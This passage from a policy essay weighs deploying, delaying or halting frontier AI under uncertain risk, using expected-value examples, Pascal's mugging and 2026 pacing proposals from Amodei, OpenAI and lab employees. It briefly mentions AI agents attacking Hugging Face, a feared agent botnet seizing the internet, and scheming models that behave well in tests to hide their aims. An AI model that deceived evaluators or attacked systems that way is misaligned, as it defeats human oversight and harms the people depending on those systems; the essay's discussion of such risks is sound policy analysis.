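| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 40% | Largest shortfall from the best option |
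|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 89 | −340 | 340 |
| Delay for tests | 77 | −32 | 32 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 89 |

Delaying is the clear choice here, but it would not be if the range went up to 70%. At 70%, delay has an expected value of −116, which falls further short of the best option than stopping does at any probability in the range. So the company still has to justify the ends of its range, though that is easier than justifying a single figure.

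The share of dangerous systems that tests would catch matters as much as the credence. If tests caught none, delay would score 80 or −1,000, and the company would do at least as well by deploying immediately. It would then have to choose between deploying and stopping, and by expected value it should stop at any credence above about 9%. If two people both put the danger at 10%, the one who trusts the tests should delay and the one who thinks they are worthless should stop. Arguing about whether the risk is really 10% would not help them, because they disagree about the tests.

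A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that officials choosing a policy need to know how much each measure would change the risk, and an overall probability of doom doesn't include that information. A cheap test that would halve a 1% risk is worth running, but a 10% risk that nobody can reduce doesn't justify any policy.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

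Most people would say that −1,000 is far too mild a score for human extinction when an ordinary success scores 100. If a dangerous system scores −1,000,000 instead, and delay therefore scores −200,000, deploying has the highest expected value only if the chance of danger is below about 1 in 40,000 (0.0025%). Stopping is best above about 0.04%, so even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is now high enough to favor stopping.

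Some philosophers consider the loss even greater because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this leads to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, however doubtful it is, because they could gain or lose an eternity. If extinction is infinitely bad, the same reasoning makes preventing it everyone's first priority at all times, whatever its probability.

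Maximizing expected value can go wrong even when the stakes are finite. In one philosophical thought experiment, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with $100 quintillion, obtained by magic. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff of $100,000, so a strict maximizer hands over the money. Assigning a smaller probability doesn't help, because the mugger can always promise more.

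One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But 200,000 independent dangers, each with a chance of one in two million, add up to nearly a 10% chance of disaster, and someone who considered them one at a time would ignore them all. Another response is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. This defeats the mugger's promises, but it also means giving up the view that a disaster is always worse if it kills more people. A more modest response is Hansson's test of alternative effects. A magician is just as likely to reward people who keep their wallets, and this cancels out the mugger's promise but not a danger supported by evidence.

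Whether this applies to AI depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor extend their criticism to estimates of a 1% risk of a catastrophe short of extinction. They argue that even 1% would justify drastic steps such as stopping AI development, because billions of lives would be at stake, but that nobody has a method that supports the estimate. A 1% risk is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. The problem with the 1% figure is its weak support, which changing the decision rule would not fix.

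A stronger argument against restrictions based on unreliable estimates concerns political legitimacy. According to this argument, a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates. For example, a government that forbade companies to release AI models openly would be asking them to give up real benefits because of a speculative danger. It is fair to require such a law to be justified. But a company that deploys a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and reasonable people can reject the belief that the system is safe enough, so the company has to justify that belief too.

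### Policies that help whatever the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. This resembles the fourth rule. The case for such policies doesn't depend on a prediction or a probability. Fixing security holes that AI agents might exploit is probably one example, since human criminals exploit them too.

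However, this condition rules out delay in the example above. Delay does best across the range from 1% to 40%, but it loses 20 points if the system is certain to be safe. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Governments would then have to meet a second condition, and security fixes alone would probably not meet it. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restricting AI development does rest on a prediction.

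### A halt

Yudkowsky and Soares base their call for a halt on the prediction in their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but a halt can be justified with less confidence. In the example, a credence of 10% is enough for someone who thinks that tests on weaker systems won't reveal the danger, and a much lower credence is enough when the stakes are higher. So their claim that safety methods must work on the first try matters more to the case for a halt than their near-certainty about the outcome.

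Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are great and because he believes that people can build it safely. If a halt held in some countries and failed in others, the world might get the danger without most of the benefits. Supporters of a halt therefore need more than the bare possibility that governments could detect and stop violations, though they don't need to be sure of it.

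### The option to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026). Their reason is that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They don't ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

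Building tools to delay deployment needs less evidence to justify it than the other proposals. Suppose people think the chance of danger is 1% but might learn next year that it is 40%. If they learn this and have no way to slow down, they will have to deploy at an expected value of −340. If they can delay, the expected value is −32. The tools would be worth 308 points in that case, so even a 1% chance of such news makes them worth about 3 points now. A serious possibility is enough to justify building them, as long as they are cheap and don't do harm of their own.

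Precautions against an uncertain danger might do some harm. In the podcast episode described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen complained that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk. Tools that could slow every AI company would give somebody a good deal of power over the industry, and they would still exist if the danger turned out to be small.

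The signatories want governments involved because companies compete. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that any lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but whatever the others do, each gains by going faster. Later events suggest this applies more to long slowdowns than to short ones. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed training its next one in November.

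### Amodei's slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei joined the calls for slower AI development, and within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps. Evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and speed limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

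Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons to pace frontier AI development. The first is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did little damage only because they weren't capable of more. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

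This approach depends on a short-range forecast of what AI systems will be able to do and on the claim that extra time would make AI safer, but not on a probability of extinction. Researchers can check much of the forecast by September 2027 by testing the best agents in isolation. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he expects another year or two of research on them to reduce the risk greatly. He would use the time for better monitoring and isolation of systems, research on alignment and on what happens inside models, and tests that are harder to evade, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

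That is the right question to ask about any delay, because a delay in which nobody learns anything does more harm than good. But Yudkowsky and Soares could use the comparison against Amodei. If a superintelligence differs from today's models as much as people differ from bacteria, the research he describes will not apply to it. His case is good if danger grows gradually from one generation of models to the next, but much weaker otherwise.

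### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei called for legislation, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes two of his proposed limits on the speed of AI development. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match. He did not specify the thresholds. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

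The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure means a better model. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

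Some precautionary rules place the burden of proof on the developer. Officials could apply them without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, which is useful when estimates range from under 1% to over 99%. Officials would still have to decide which level of capability is dangerous. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help little with that because it doesn't show what the model would do. They would also need safety tests that a scheming model, one that behaves well in testing to hide its real aims, couldn't pass.

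In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi, who is more worried than Amodei, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, and thinks that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, the company encourages others to race too. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. To hold either company to its word, outsiders would need to know in advance what evidence would make it stop.
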